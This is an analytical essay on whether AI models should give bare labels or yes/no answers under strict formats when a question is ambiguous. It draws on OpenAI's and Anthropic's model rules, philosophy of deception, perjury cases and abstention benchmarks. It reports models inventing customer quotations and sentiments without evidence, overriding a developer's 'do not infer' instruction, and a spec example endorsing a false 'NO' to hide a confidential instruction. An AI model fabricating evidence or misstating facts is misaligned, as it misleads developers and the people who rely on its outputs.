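Another passage covers formats that are too small for the best answer, such as a JSON schema or a one-word limit. It says the model should typically give the best answer that fits, and should refuse only if it can't follow the format without violating a higher-level instruction. When the model does refuse, it should do so within the format if the format allows it, and otherwise break the format and refuse in plain text.

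Under these rules, the login ticket gets "billing" or "technical". A model that thinks "both" is the best answer should still pick one, since neither label breaks a rule. If the developer had put "unknown" on the list, choosing it would also follow the format, but OpenAI doesn't explain how unsure a model should be before choosing it.

The first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, described a setting called `interactive` that let developers signal directly whether a person or a program would read the output. It was on by default, and switching it off told the assistant to skip clarifying questions and chatty text and return only the requested content. By October 2025, the only setting on OpenAI's list was a limit on output length, and the model had to work out from the request who or what would read its answer. A JSON schema in the request shows that a program will read it, and so does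 an instruction such as "just the code, with no formatting". Without such a sign, the model should assume that it is talking to a person.

A few words of instruction can change which answer is correct. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for an HTML form "with no markdown formatting", and the model should return bare code. Without those words, the model should instead say "Sure!" and put the code in a formatted block. Similarly, if a script sends "Is this ticket about billing?" without a schema or any instruction about format, the model may reply with a question that the script can't read.

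OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two revisions to the Model Spec since October 2025, a December 2025 update about teenage users and a broader revision on August 18, 2026. The August changes cover teenagers, questions with false or unsupported premises, outdated guidance for older models, and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". None of these concerns formats, though the summary also mentions a few other small changes. The format rules have probably survived, but the new section might strengthen the case for saying so when a model can't do what a format requires.

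### Where the examples draw the line

OpenAI illustrates a justified format break with a user who demands a YES or NO answer on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. The model should decline in a sentence, because either answer could disclose private information. Even "NO" would rule out one first digit. Protecting privacy is a root rule, so it outranks the user's format. The refusal does not depend on the model's uncertainty, since a model that knew the number should give the same reply.

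Breaking the format is a last resort even for dangerous requests. If a user asks for instructions, in iambic pentameter, for mailing anthrax, the model should refuse in iambic pentameter. In one unusual case, OpenAI accepts a false answer in the required format. The model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve", and a user trying to uncover it asks for a YES or NO answer on whether the model has recently seen a phrase from that instruction. OpenAI lists "NO" as the compliant answer and labels it a lie. Refusing to answer would reveal the secret here, unlike in the phone number case.

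The example closest to an ordinary ambiguous question is a code translation task. A developer asks the model to turn a short Python function into JavaScript and to output only valid JavaScript. The function reads a file from disk, which JavaScript does differently in a browser than in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside one. The developer hasn't said where the code will run. Asking would violate the instruction, so the compliant answer assumes Node.js and opens with a code comment that states this assumption. Because comments are valid JavaScript, the model can disclose its guess within the required format, even though the developer didn't plan for a way to do so.

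In a second coding example, the format comes first instead. A developer asks the model to add type annotations to a Python function and output only the modified code. The function is supposed to find the smallest number in a list, but a bug makes it return zero if all the numbers are positive. OpenAI wants the model to neither fix nor mention the bug. If a user made the same request in a chat, the model should add the annotations and then point out the bug.

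These two examples are hard to reconcile. Python allows comments too, so the model could have flagged the bug as it flagged Node.js. OpenAI also tells models to carry out such transformations "without comment" when a program will read the result, yet the JavaScript answer contains a comment. One possible explanation is that the model chose Node.js itself and so has to account for that choice, whereas the bug was already in the developer's code. On that reading, a model has more reason to flag its choice of "billing" for an unclear ticket than to flag a mistake it copied. But OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, and a required enum has no room for a comment.

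Developers can also give the model a way to express doubt. For example, suppose the developer of a coding-help application forbids plain-text replies but supplies a tool called `ask_clarifying_question`. A user asks for more efficient code, which could mean faster code or code that uses less memory. The model should use the tool to ask which one the user means, since asking in plain text would break the rules.

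### The argument for compliance

The authority levels yield a short argument for giving the bare label:

1. Expressing uncertainty is a guideline.
2. Developers and users can override a guideline implicitly.
3. A format that leaves no room for doubt does so.

The model should therefore give its best guess without stating its doubts. The argument is valid, and OpenAI's examples are mostly consistent with its conclusion, but each premise needs some qualification.

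The first premise is true of the "Express uncertainty" section, but two user-level rules also cover expressing doubt. Under "Do not lie", OpenAI tells the model not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, and to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. Under a rule about avoiding errors, a model that isn't confident enough should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. A developer can override both rules, but only explicitly.

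Is "return exactly one label" explicit enough? It certainly rules out a note beside the label. It does not mention doubt, though, and the developer may never have thought about tickets that fit both queues. The example of the silent bug suggests that OpenAI considers an "output only" instruction sufficient, since the developer would surely want to know about the bug. But in that example the model makes no claim about whether the code works, whereas a label is the model's own claim about the ticket. (Whether an unqualified label misleads anyone depends on what its readers take it to mean.)

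A format requirement that switches off "Express uncertainty" does not seem to switch off any part of the user-level rule "Do not lie", because OpenAI states that nobody can override that rule implicitly. A defender of the argument could reply that "Do not lie" refers to "Express uncertainty" for the details of when to speak up, so perhaps it requires nothing once the format has switched off that guideline. But this would let a developer implicitly cancel part of a user-level rule by cancelling the guideline beneath it.

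The second premise is correct, but it applies equally to the rule that favours the format. The instruction to go ahead despite some ambiguity is also a guideline, so it doesn't outrank the guideline on uncertainty. The format comes first because the developer asked for it, and the developer can change that by asking for something else.

In one such case in Usman's tests, the prompt told models not to infer sentiment, but GPT-5.5 filled in the required field anyway. The argument for compliance doesn't justify this, because the instruction not to guess came from the developer and so wasn't a guideline that a schema could implicitly override. The model couldn't satisfy both of the developer's demands. OpenAI tells models to resolve such conflicts by considering the overall purpose, and a developer who writes "do not infer sentiment" presumably doesn't want an inferred sentiment.

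The third premise is the weakest because it is a claim about what the developer wanted. A root rule requires the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, including the plausible goals of developers, users and third parties. For the login ticket, the instruction's intent matches its wording. The company has two queues, and somebody has to open the ticket. If the label is wrong, an agent transfers the ticket, but if the model replies with a paragraph, the program may fail and nobody sees the ticket.

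Suppose a law firm asks for "yes" or "no" on whether each of 5,000 leases allows subletting, and 200 are unclear. The firm would almost certainly want to know which 200, but it would rather have a list of them than 200 paragraphs in a column that its software reads as "yes" or "no". The root rule on intent is a good reason for the model to use any flag the format allows, but a much weaker reason to break the format.

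Under OpenAI's guideline on clarifying questions, the model should attempt the task unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous. The guideline gives no threshold for either. A 55–45 split between two defensible labels probably counts as "some" ambiguity, but a ticket that reads only "Still not right" might be too ambiguous to label.

The guideline on uncertainty ranks outcomes, but the ranking doesn't settle the matter either. From best to worst, the outcomes are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A required enum rules out both hedged answers, so the remaining options are a right label, no answer and a wrong label, in that order. The order alone isn't enough to decide whether a 55% chance of the best outcome is worth a 45% chance of the worst.

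### Do high stakes license a format break?

Suppose the company replaces its labels with "close" and "keep", and its program permanently deletes a customer's account whenever the model returns "close". A customer writes, "I'm finished with this account until March." They might want to close it and open a new one later, or they might just be going away.

A root rule in the OpenAI document requires the model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to avoid unpleasant surprises for the user. If the model had a tool for deleting accounts, the rule would clearly apply and the model should check with someone first. In this case, the model only returns a word, and the developer's code does the deleting. OpenAI's list of side effects includes sending emails, deleting files and spending money, which all result from the assistant's own actions. It would be odd for the rule to depend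 on whether the model or the developer's code deletes the account, since the customer loses the same data either way, but the text can be read that way.

Even if the rule applies, it doesn't yet justify breaking the format. OpenAI tells a model that can't determine the user's intent to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can. "Keep" is a safe guess because the customer can still ask to close the account. The model should arguably return "keep" even if the customer is slightly more likely to have meant "close". The high stakes change which label the model should choose, but it can still return one the program can read.

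A model has to break the format when no permitted value is safe. For example, a hospital's program might ask which of two mislabelled blood samples belongs to a patient who needs a transfusion, and accept only "A" or "B". If the records don't show which one, either answer could kill the patient. Following the format would then violate a root rule, so under OpenAI's passage on formats, the model should refuse, in text if it has to. The phone number example relies on the same clause. The rules therefore seem to allow a model to break the format because of doubt, but only when the possible harm brings in a higher rule. This is an inference, because both of OpenAI's examples for the passage concern content that the model must not provide.

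The licence would be hard to use in practice. The prompt often doesn't show what a label will trigger, and OpenAI acknowledges that in API applications the model can't even determine whether there is an end user other than the developer. From the prompt alone, "close" might look like a tag for a monthly report. OpenAI also tells models to avoid significant *unapproved* risks, and a developer who connects deletion to a one-word label may have approved some of the risk. Constrained decoding would also block the refusal, whatever the rules required.

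### When the input doesn't contain the answer

The instruction to go ahead covers ambiguity in the query but doesn't mention missing evidence. A root-level passage suggests a different response when evidence is missing. If an instruction is beyond the model's capabilities, OpenAI tells it to say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions, or to refuse if it can't proceed.

On Usman's untranscribed tickets, GPT-5.5 did what the passage requires when it wrote in the quote field that no quote was available. The sentiment field is harder to judge, because the rest of the ticket gave "frustrated" some support and it could be defended as the best answer that fit. That defense doesn't apply to the social media posts. On this reading, the Model Spec gives much less room to fill in a field when evidence is missing than when a question is ambiguous.

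### Claude's permission to decline a one-word answer

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts. *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a documentation page with a Russian title and an English prompt, gives the version from June 9, 2026. The prompt's passage on even-handedness tells Claude to treat moral and political questions as sincere, but adds that this charity "applies to the topic, not every requested format". When someone asks for a single word, or a plain yes or no, about "complex or contested issues or figures", Claude may decline to be that brief, answer at more length, and explain why a short reply would be unsuitable.

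The permission is fairly new. The prompts Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in the autumn of 2025 don't contain it. Anthropic has kept it since June, and it appears in both the September prompt, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and the November prompt, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). In the September prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to say that it doesn't know a name, figure or other fact, "rather than guessing", when it has no real basis for one. Under new rules about politicians in the November prompt, Claude should answer requests for a judgment fully and state settled facts plainly, but it may decline to give a yes-or-no verdict on a contested question.

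None of this applies to the ticket system. Anthropic says that updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, where developers write their own. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its command-line coding tool, or parts of the chat apps' prompt. Usman tested the Claude models through a command-line tool, so the published permission can't explain why Haiku kept refusing in prose.

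Through the API, Claude's behaviour depends on its training and on what the developer writes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. Under it, Claude has to weigh requests from Anthropic, the operators who build on the API, and end users. These correspond roughly to the parties at OpenAI's system, developer and user levels.

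### How far apart are the two companies?

The two sets of rules mostly cover different situations. Anthropic's prompt uses "contested issues" to mean political and ethical ones, so a support ticket doesn't count. For ordinary ambiguity in a chat, the companies give similar advice. Anthropic tells Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. OpenAI wants its model to answer a question about popular colleges in Rochester for Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester. OpenAI prefers a clarifying question in some cases, such as when a user asks for the roster of "the Giants" and nothing indicates which team they follow.

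OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules could conflict when a person in a chat app demands a one-word answer to a contested question. OpenAI's passage on format mentions one-word limits and doesn't exempt controversial subjects. In one example, a user asks for only "Yes" or "No" on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI says the model should answer "Yes" and counts a paragraph about the question's complexity as a violation. But OpenAI presents this question as having no moral ambiguity, so Anthropic's permission might not apply to it.

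OpenAI is less strict when a debate has two real sides. In another example, a user insists that the model pick one, and the model replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin and landing on "YES". The reply picks a side but makes it obvious that the choice means nothing, which takes more than one word. The user had not set a one-word limit, so the example doesn't show what OpenAI would want with one. Anthropic's wording is also only a permission, so a Claude model that answers "yes" has not broken any rule in the prompt.

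The difference shrinks further when software sends the questions. If a researcher submits a thousand contested survey questions through OpenAI's API and allows one word for each answer, the Model Spec tells the model to give a one-word answer in nearly every case. When the same questions go to Claude through Anthropic's API, the prompt includes the permission to decline only if the researcher adds it.

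## Is a bare answer to an ambiguous question dishonest?

A rule that permits a bare answer doesn't make the answer honest. A critic could argue that a model deceives the reader when it answers with a bare "yes", because it knowingly conveys that the question has a settled answer when it doesn't believe there is one.

A bare answer to an ambiguous question is sometimes dishonest, depending largely on whether the reader knows how little the format allowed the model to say. Made-up evidence is much harder to defend, regardless of who reads it.

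### Lying, misleading and deceiving

A bare label is usually not a lie. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. A model that returns "billing" for the login ticket doesn't believe that "billing" is false. (It makes no difference that a program reads the label first. The entry allows that people can lie to each other through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's ATM.)

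Some philosophers define lying more broadly. The entry cites Seana Shiffrin's view that people also lie if they assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. By that standard, a model that is undecided between the labels would lie if it asserted without qualification that the ticket is about billing. So it matters whether giving a forced label counts as that unqualified assertion or as a weaker one.

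A bare answer can mislead without being a lie. The philosopher Jennifer Saul describes a deliberately misleading statement as a true one that the speaker uses to lead the audience into a false belief (*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, 2021). In an earlier paper, she argues that misleading people this way is morally no better than lying to them, except in very special contexts (*Just go ahead and lie*, 2012). If she is right, the literal truth of "billing" is a poor defence for a model that knows its reader will misunderstand it.

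On some accounts, a speaker can deceive someone without disbelieving what they say. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. But many philosophers require intent, and call it merely misleading when a speaker causes a false belief by accident. This requirement weakens the charge that a bare answer is deceptive, since a model could foresee that some readers will misunderstand a label without intending them to.

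People disagree about whether language models believe or intend anything. This argument requires only a weaker sense of "belief", in which a model believes a question is open if it would describe the question as open given the room.

### What a forced label conveys

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how speakers convey more than they say. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the conversation requires and saying only what they have adequate evidence for. Suppose two people are planning a trip through France and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." A cooperative speaker who knew the town would have named it, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know it.

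Similar reasoning explains why an unqualified answer usually sounds confident. If a support agent asks a colleague what the login ticket is about and the colleague says "billing", the agent will infer that there probably isn't a second problem, because the colleague could easily have mentioned one and the agent would have wanted to know. But the model in the ticket system had to return one of two words, so it could not have mentioned a second problem. Someone who knows this can't infer anything from the fact that its answer leaves out the login.

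Grice's account requires both sides to have the facts behind such an inference, and to know or assume that they both do. Context can also cancel the implication by making clear that the speaker isn't following the usual maxims. A one-label format does this only for readers who know about it. The word "billing" can therefore mean "this is the closest fit" to one reader and "this is settled" to another, and the answer can be called deceptive only if someone reads it the second way.

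For the second kind, giving a label is a much weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry distinguishes assertions from weaker acts such as guesses and conjectures, which also present something as true in some sense. If everyone involved knows that "billing" means "billing fits better than technical", a model that leans towards "billing" reports its judgment accurately by giving that label.

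The model could still be dishonest about which label fits best. If it judged "technical" the better fit but returned "billing" because the technical team was busy, it would be misreporting its judgment, even to a developer who had asked only for the closest fit.

Constrained decoding complicates this, because it may have blocked the answer the model would otherwise have given. The encyclopedia's entry on lying describes Alan Donagan's definition, under which only a freely made statement can be a lie. It also describes an argument that coerced speech is not genuine assertion. Critics find definitions like Donagan's too lenient. But even if a model asserts nothing when its answer of "both" is blocked, readers still see "billing" and may draw a false conclusion. In that case, the developer who restricted the output should explain what the label means.

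### When the model has no settled view to hide

The charge of dishonesty also assumes that the model sees the question as ambiguous. If it has missed the second reading, answering "billing" is an honest mistake, just as someone isn't lying when they repeat a falsehood they believe.

In borderline cases, where no fact settles whether a label applies, the model might regard "yes" as neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can't lie, in the traditional sense, by saying something they believe to be neither true nor false. Its example is a childless beggar who says "All my children need medical attention." Someone might hold that the sentence is neither true nor false because the children don't exist, but the beggar is still trying to deceive. Similarly, the lack of a true answer doesn't excuse a bare "yes" if the model expects the reader to take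 that "yes" as a finding.

### Four cases

Leaving out a caveat deceives nobody if the user has already stated it. Suppose someone pastes in a poem and writes, "I know 'good' could mean lots of things, but is this good? One word." A reply of "yes" conveys little more than a favourable overall impression, and the user knows that. But the user has only acknowledged that "good" is ambiguous. If the message cut off after four lines of a long poem, a bare "yes" would suggest that the model had read the whole poem.

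Suppose the support system handles 1,000 tickets in a month, of which 300 are only about billing, 300 are only about technical faults, and 400 are about both. If the model leans slightly towards "billing" on all 400 mixed tickets and so labels them that way, the manager's chart shows 700 billing tickets and 300 technical ones. Billing and technical faults each appear in 700 tickets, but the manager, who never saw the prompt, concludes that billing causes more than twice as much trouble.

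Every label on that chart is defensible as the closest fit, which illustrates Saul's point that statistics can mislead without being false. It is less clear that the model deceived the manager. People can deceive someone they aren't addressing, but a model with no information about the chart can't be trying to mislead the chart's readers.

*Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) supports the same verdict. It defines dishonesty as expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether by saying it or hinting at it. The speaker must intend the audience to recognise what is being expressed, so merely causing a false belief doesn't count. By that test, the model hasn't been dishonest with a manager the prompt didn't mention. The developer, who knows both the prompt and the chart, should add a note saying that each ticket appears once, under its closest fit. The model's answer would be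 less excusable if the prompt had said that managers would read the totals as findings.

A school's program sends a model a student's file with the question "Has this student stopped cheating? Yes or no." Nothing in the file suggests that the student ever cheated. "Yes" implies that the student used to cheat, and "no" implies that the student still does. Both answers imply past cheating because it is a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion, the main test for a presupposition is whether it survives negation: "John managed to stop in time" and "John didn't manage to stop in time" both imply that John tried.

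A speaker can cancel the implication in the negative sentence by adding "He didn't even try." The model could likewise say, "No, and there is no sign that the student ever cheated." Someone could defend a bare "no" as literally true, but a teacher who reads it will think the student is cheating. Barber would probably count that answer as dishonest. One of Barber's examples is a job applicant who tells the hiring committee, "I never realised Mr H was fired for selling commercially sensitive information." Mr H was not fired for that, so the applicant has expressed a false accusation without stating it.

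Explaining that the label means "closest fit" doesn't help here because, unlike two readings of a ticket, both options contain the same unsupported accusation. An honest answer has to reject the question's assumption, which requires either an escape value, such as "neither", or breaking the required format.

Usman's support tickets have a field for a verbatim quotation from a call nobody transcribed. An invented quotation asserts that the customer said particular words. Grice's maxim about evidence applies directly, since the model has nothing to base the words on. A developer could make the invention harmless by asking for an imaginary quotation and labelling it as one, but people reading a field called "customer quote" will take the words to be the customer's own.

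### Choosing a reading and inventing evidence

One way to tell an acceptable best guess from a fabrication is to imagine adding a full explanation to each answer. "Billing, taking the charge as the main complaint" is still a reasonable answer, because the reader can see which interpretation the model chose and check it against the ticket. "The customer said 'I'm furious', although there is no record of what the customer said" contradicts itself. No interpretation of the question justifies the quotation, so the model left out the fact that it had no answer.

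Some answers fall between these cases. When GPT-5.5 answered "frustrated" for an untranscribed ticket, it had some evidence, but an explanation would have shown that the answer was a weak guess. A model that describes the mood of replies it has never seen fails the same test.

Inventing evidence can also do damage beyond the answer. Barber compares telling someone a falsehood with planting misleading clues, such as scattering a neighbour's rubbish so that they think there are foxes about. Others can trace a false statement to an unreliable speaker more easily than they can trace planted clues. A made-up quotation has some of the faults of both, because it is a false statement that, once in the database, an analyst may use as evidence of what customers think.

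### The witness who told the literal truth

Witnesses also have to answer narrow questions, and American perjury law is surprisingly lenient towards misleading answers. In 1966, a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no. Asked whether he ever had, he replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but he didn't mention that he had used a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

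A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger wrote that the perjury statute covers a witness who states something he does not believe, not one who merely implies it. If an answer doesn't answer the question, the lawyer has to notice and ask again.

The Court drew a similar line in *Thompson v. United States* (Roberts, 2025), holding that a different statute, which prohibits false statements to certain bodies, does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. Patrick Thompson had taken out three loans totalling $219,000 from one bank and told a federal agency that he had borrowed $110,000. The Court agreed that context matters in judging whether a statement is false, and left a lower court to decide whether a jury could find that Thompson's statements were false.

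The closest legal parallel to an ambiguous prompt is in *Perjury Cases*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice page for prosecutors. It advises that answers to ambiguous questions cannot support a perjury charge, particularly if nobody could reasonably expect the witness to understand the question. This favours the model, since the developer wrote the question and chose the possible answers. But the page also cites a ruling that a witness can't defend a false answer by supplying unstated premises that would make it true. Likewise, the fact that a computer processed the payment doesn't justify a model's labelling a plain overcharge "technical".

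The two cases differ in several ways, most of which count against the model. Burger's reasoning depends on cross-examination, in which an alert lawyer can ask another question, but the ticket program queries the model only once. Bronston's answer was also plainly about his company rather than himself, which should have warned the lawyer, whereas a forced label always looks like a complete answer.

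A footnote to the opinion discusses an example closer to a label, in which a witness who entered a store fifty times says "five" when asked how many times. Burger doubted that this was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question, and noted that the answer "contains nothing to alert the questioner". A model's answer has the same defect if a developer asks for every topic in a ticket that covers several and the model returns only "billing", but not if the developer asks for the single closest topic.

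Burger observed in another footnote that the law is stricter about fraud, where people choose and arrange the true statements they present, than about testimony, where lawyers largely control what information is presented. The developer who designs the dashboard's chart is more like someone choosing and arranging statements, while the model that fills in one label is more like a witness.

Perjury law also determines only when to punish someone, which is a much narrower question than whether they were honest. Burger accepted that Bronston's answer might reasonably mislead someone in casual conversation and may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade". Barber calls the ruling's leniency "a peculiar concession" and argues that the law could require witnesses to be honest without making them responsible for every false belief they cause. A user who asks an assistant for help can surely expect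 at least that much honesty.

Declining to answer can also be dishonest. In court, a witness who falsely claims not to remember can face a perjury charge if prosecutors can prove that the witness did remember. Likewise, a model that returns "unknown" for a question it can answer misreports its ability to answer.

### Whose acceptance counts

Defenders of the bare answer can argue that breaking the format is paternalistic. A developer may know that many tickets fit both labels and still want one label for each. That is a reasonable choice about the developer's own system, and a model that replies with a paragraph overrides it. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that telling an untruth to someone who has expressly consented to hear it is not a lie, because that person has given up the right to judge for themselves on that matter. A best guess is far less objectionable than an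 untruth, so consent should cover it too.

But the developer has to know what they are accepting. A developer who never thought about mixed tickets hasn't agreed to guesses about them, although the instruction to return exactly one label is some evidence of agreement. By Grotius's reasoning, people can give up only their own right to judge, unless they have authority over someone else's. The developer can therefore accept a guess for themselves, but not for the manager who reads the chart.

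There is a good case for keeping to the format in the ticket system. The model usually can't tell who else will read its output, and an explanation that broke the format would end up in an error log while the manager looked at the same chart with one ticket missing. A note on the chart would help far more than a refusal. This argument doesn't apply to the student's file, because the teacher who reads the answer never agreed to treat it as a guess, and the school's program built an accusation into the question without the student's agreement.

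## Does the model notice the ambiguity, and does its confidence show it?

A bare answer hides uncertainty only if the model was uncertain. Models often detect that a question is unclear or unanswerable when asked to check, but otherwise they seldom mention it. Their confidence scores help separate right answers from wrong ones, but are much less useful for identifying questions with no single right answer.

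### Noticing and saying

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether their answers show it. They used 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models, all now old, answered the questions and separately judged whether each one was ambiguous. When judging, they often recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When asked just to respond to the questions, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

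The judging scores overstate how well the models notice ambiguity, though. Most of the models did noticeably worse on the clear questions because they tended to call those ambiguous too. A model that called every question ambiguous would get 100% of the ambiguous ones right without detecting any ambiguity. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. If the other models spoke up whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would interrupt users over many clear questions.

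*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models express doubt when they should. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't said what the dog weighs. Any caveat or expression of doubt counted as abstention, which made the test easy to pass. Even so, results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger Llama models did no better than small ones. The models were free to write prose, so a restrictive format can't explain why they failed to abstain.

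Telling models that they may decline helps a lot. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested sixteen models on pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair showed the outcome, while in the other a wall hid it or the video stopped too early to tell. Some questions were also unanswerable as worded. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of unanswerable cases in which each model abstained. The last column gives the percentage of answerable cases in which each wrongly abstained after being told it could.

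| Model | Free text | JSON | Told to say "I don't know" if evidence is lacking | Wrongly abstained when told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 54 | 78 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 28 | 83 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL Think | 29 | 35 | 74 | 6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3 | 3 | 34 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 46 | 76 | 26 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35 | 15 | 46 | 13 |

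Asking for JSON changed the rate by no more than seven points for every model except LLaVA. But this JSON had a field for the model's reasons as well as its answer, so it left more room to express doubt than a required enum does. The instruction to admit ignorance had a much larger effect and caused few unnecessary abstentions in most models. The exception was Gemma, which declined to answer a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

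### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives researchers another place to look for doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects reasoning training targets. Their working contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. Giving them more room to reason made them more accurate but did not make them abstain more, and on one dataset they abstained less.

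Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, and Pramono and colleagues found that reasoning's effect on abstention depends on the model. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate by 4 to 13 percentage points across their datasets. It lowered Qwen3-VL's rate, from 82% to 72% on questions with a false premise.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models maths problems that lacked necessary information or made no sense, and told them to reply "I don't know" in such cases. The models did so for 17% to 54% of the problems. In other cases they made up the missing information or repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted the stuck runs and asked for an answer, the models correctly said "I don't know" in more than half of them. The models could also often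 explain what was wrong with a problem, although the prompt had already told them that it was unanswerable.

The same researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. This shows that the activations differ between the two kinds of problem, but they might differ because of the wording, so it doesn't establish that the model recognized which problems were unanswerable.

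In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested that possibility on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The results are given as AUROC, which here is the chance that a score ranks a random unanswerable question as less answerable than a random answerable one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. On one benchmark the probes reached 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the word-based classifier 0.59. So the models seem to carry some information about the problem beyond the question's wording, but much less than the first benchmark's results suggest.

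Asking the models directly whether a Reddit question's premise was sound worked less well than using the probes, with a best score of 0.67. When Wagner told a model to check premises before answering, it challenged 57% of the sound ones.

### Measuring confidence

If models won't volunteer their doubts, a developer can ask for a number instead. A model is well calibrated if that number matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use two common measures:

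Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (n_b/n) × |average confidence in group b − share correct in group b|

Here pᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To compute the ECE, the researcher sorts the n answers into groups by confidence, for example 80% to 90%, and n_b is the number of answers in group b. Lower values are better for both measures.

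Suppose a model labels ten clear support tickets with 90% confidence each and gets seven right. Its ECE is |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2, and its Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. With 70% confidence on each ticket, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.21. It would then be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the three mistakes, since every ticket would have the same number. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, and here it would be 0.5.

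ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 four-option questions and had them return an answer and a percentage in JSON. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while five models did worse than the guesser and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The paper treats these scores as measures of calibration, but the Brier score also rewards getting more answers right. Opus, which the paper calls the best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question.

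One type of question had an unknowable answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The format required the models to choose an option, but they could express doubt in the confidence field. The stronger models mostly gave these answers 25% confidence, which clearly indicated a guess.

### Where the number comes from

A confidence figure usually comes from one of three sources. Software can read the token probabilities, such as the 0.545 assigned to "billing" for the login ticket under constrained decoding. The developer can ask the model to state a percentage. Or the program can give the model the same ticket ten times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common label appears. If "billing" appears six times, the confidence is 60%.

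*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared all three on five text-classification datasets. The figures are averages over nine open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models chose the right label 71% to 72% of the time under every method listed.

| Source of confidence | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
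| Token probabilities, plain label | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Token probabilities, label inside JSON | 0.760 | 0.222 |
| Percentage in a JSON field before the label | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| Percentage in a JSON field after the label | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Five-step scale in words, after the label | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.569 | 0.254 |

Token probabilities were the best guide to which labels were wrong, but the scale in words, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", was closest to the models' real accuracy on average. A manager who wants to know how far to trust a monthly total might prefer the scale, while someone who wants to send the doubtful tickets to a person needs the token probabilities.

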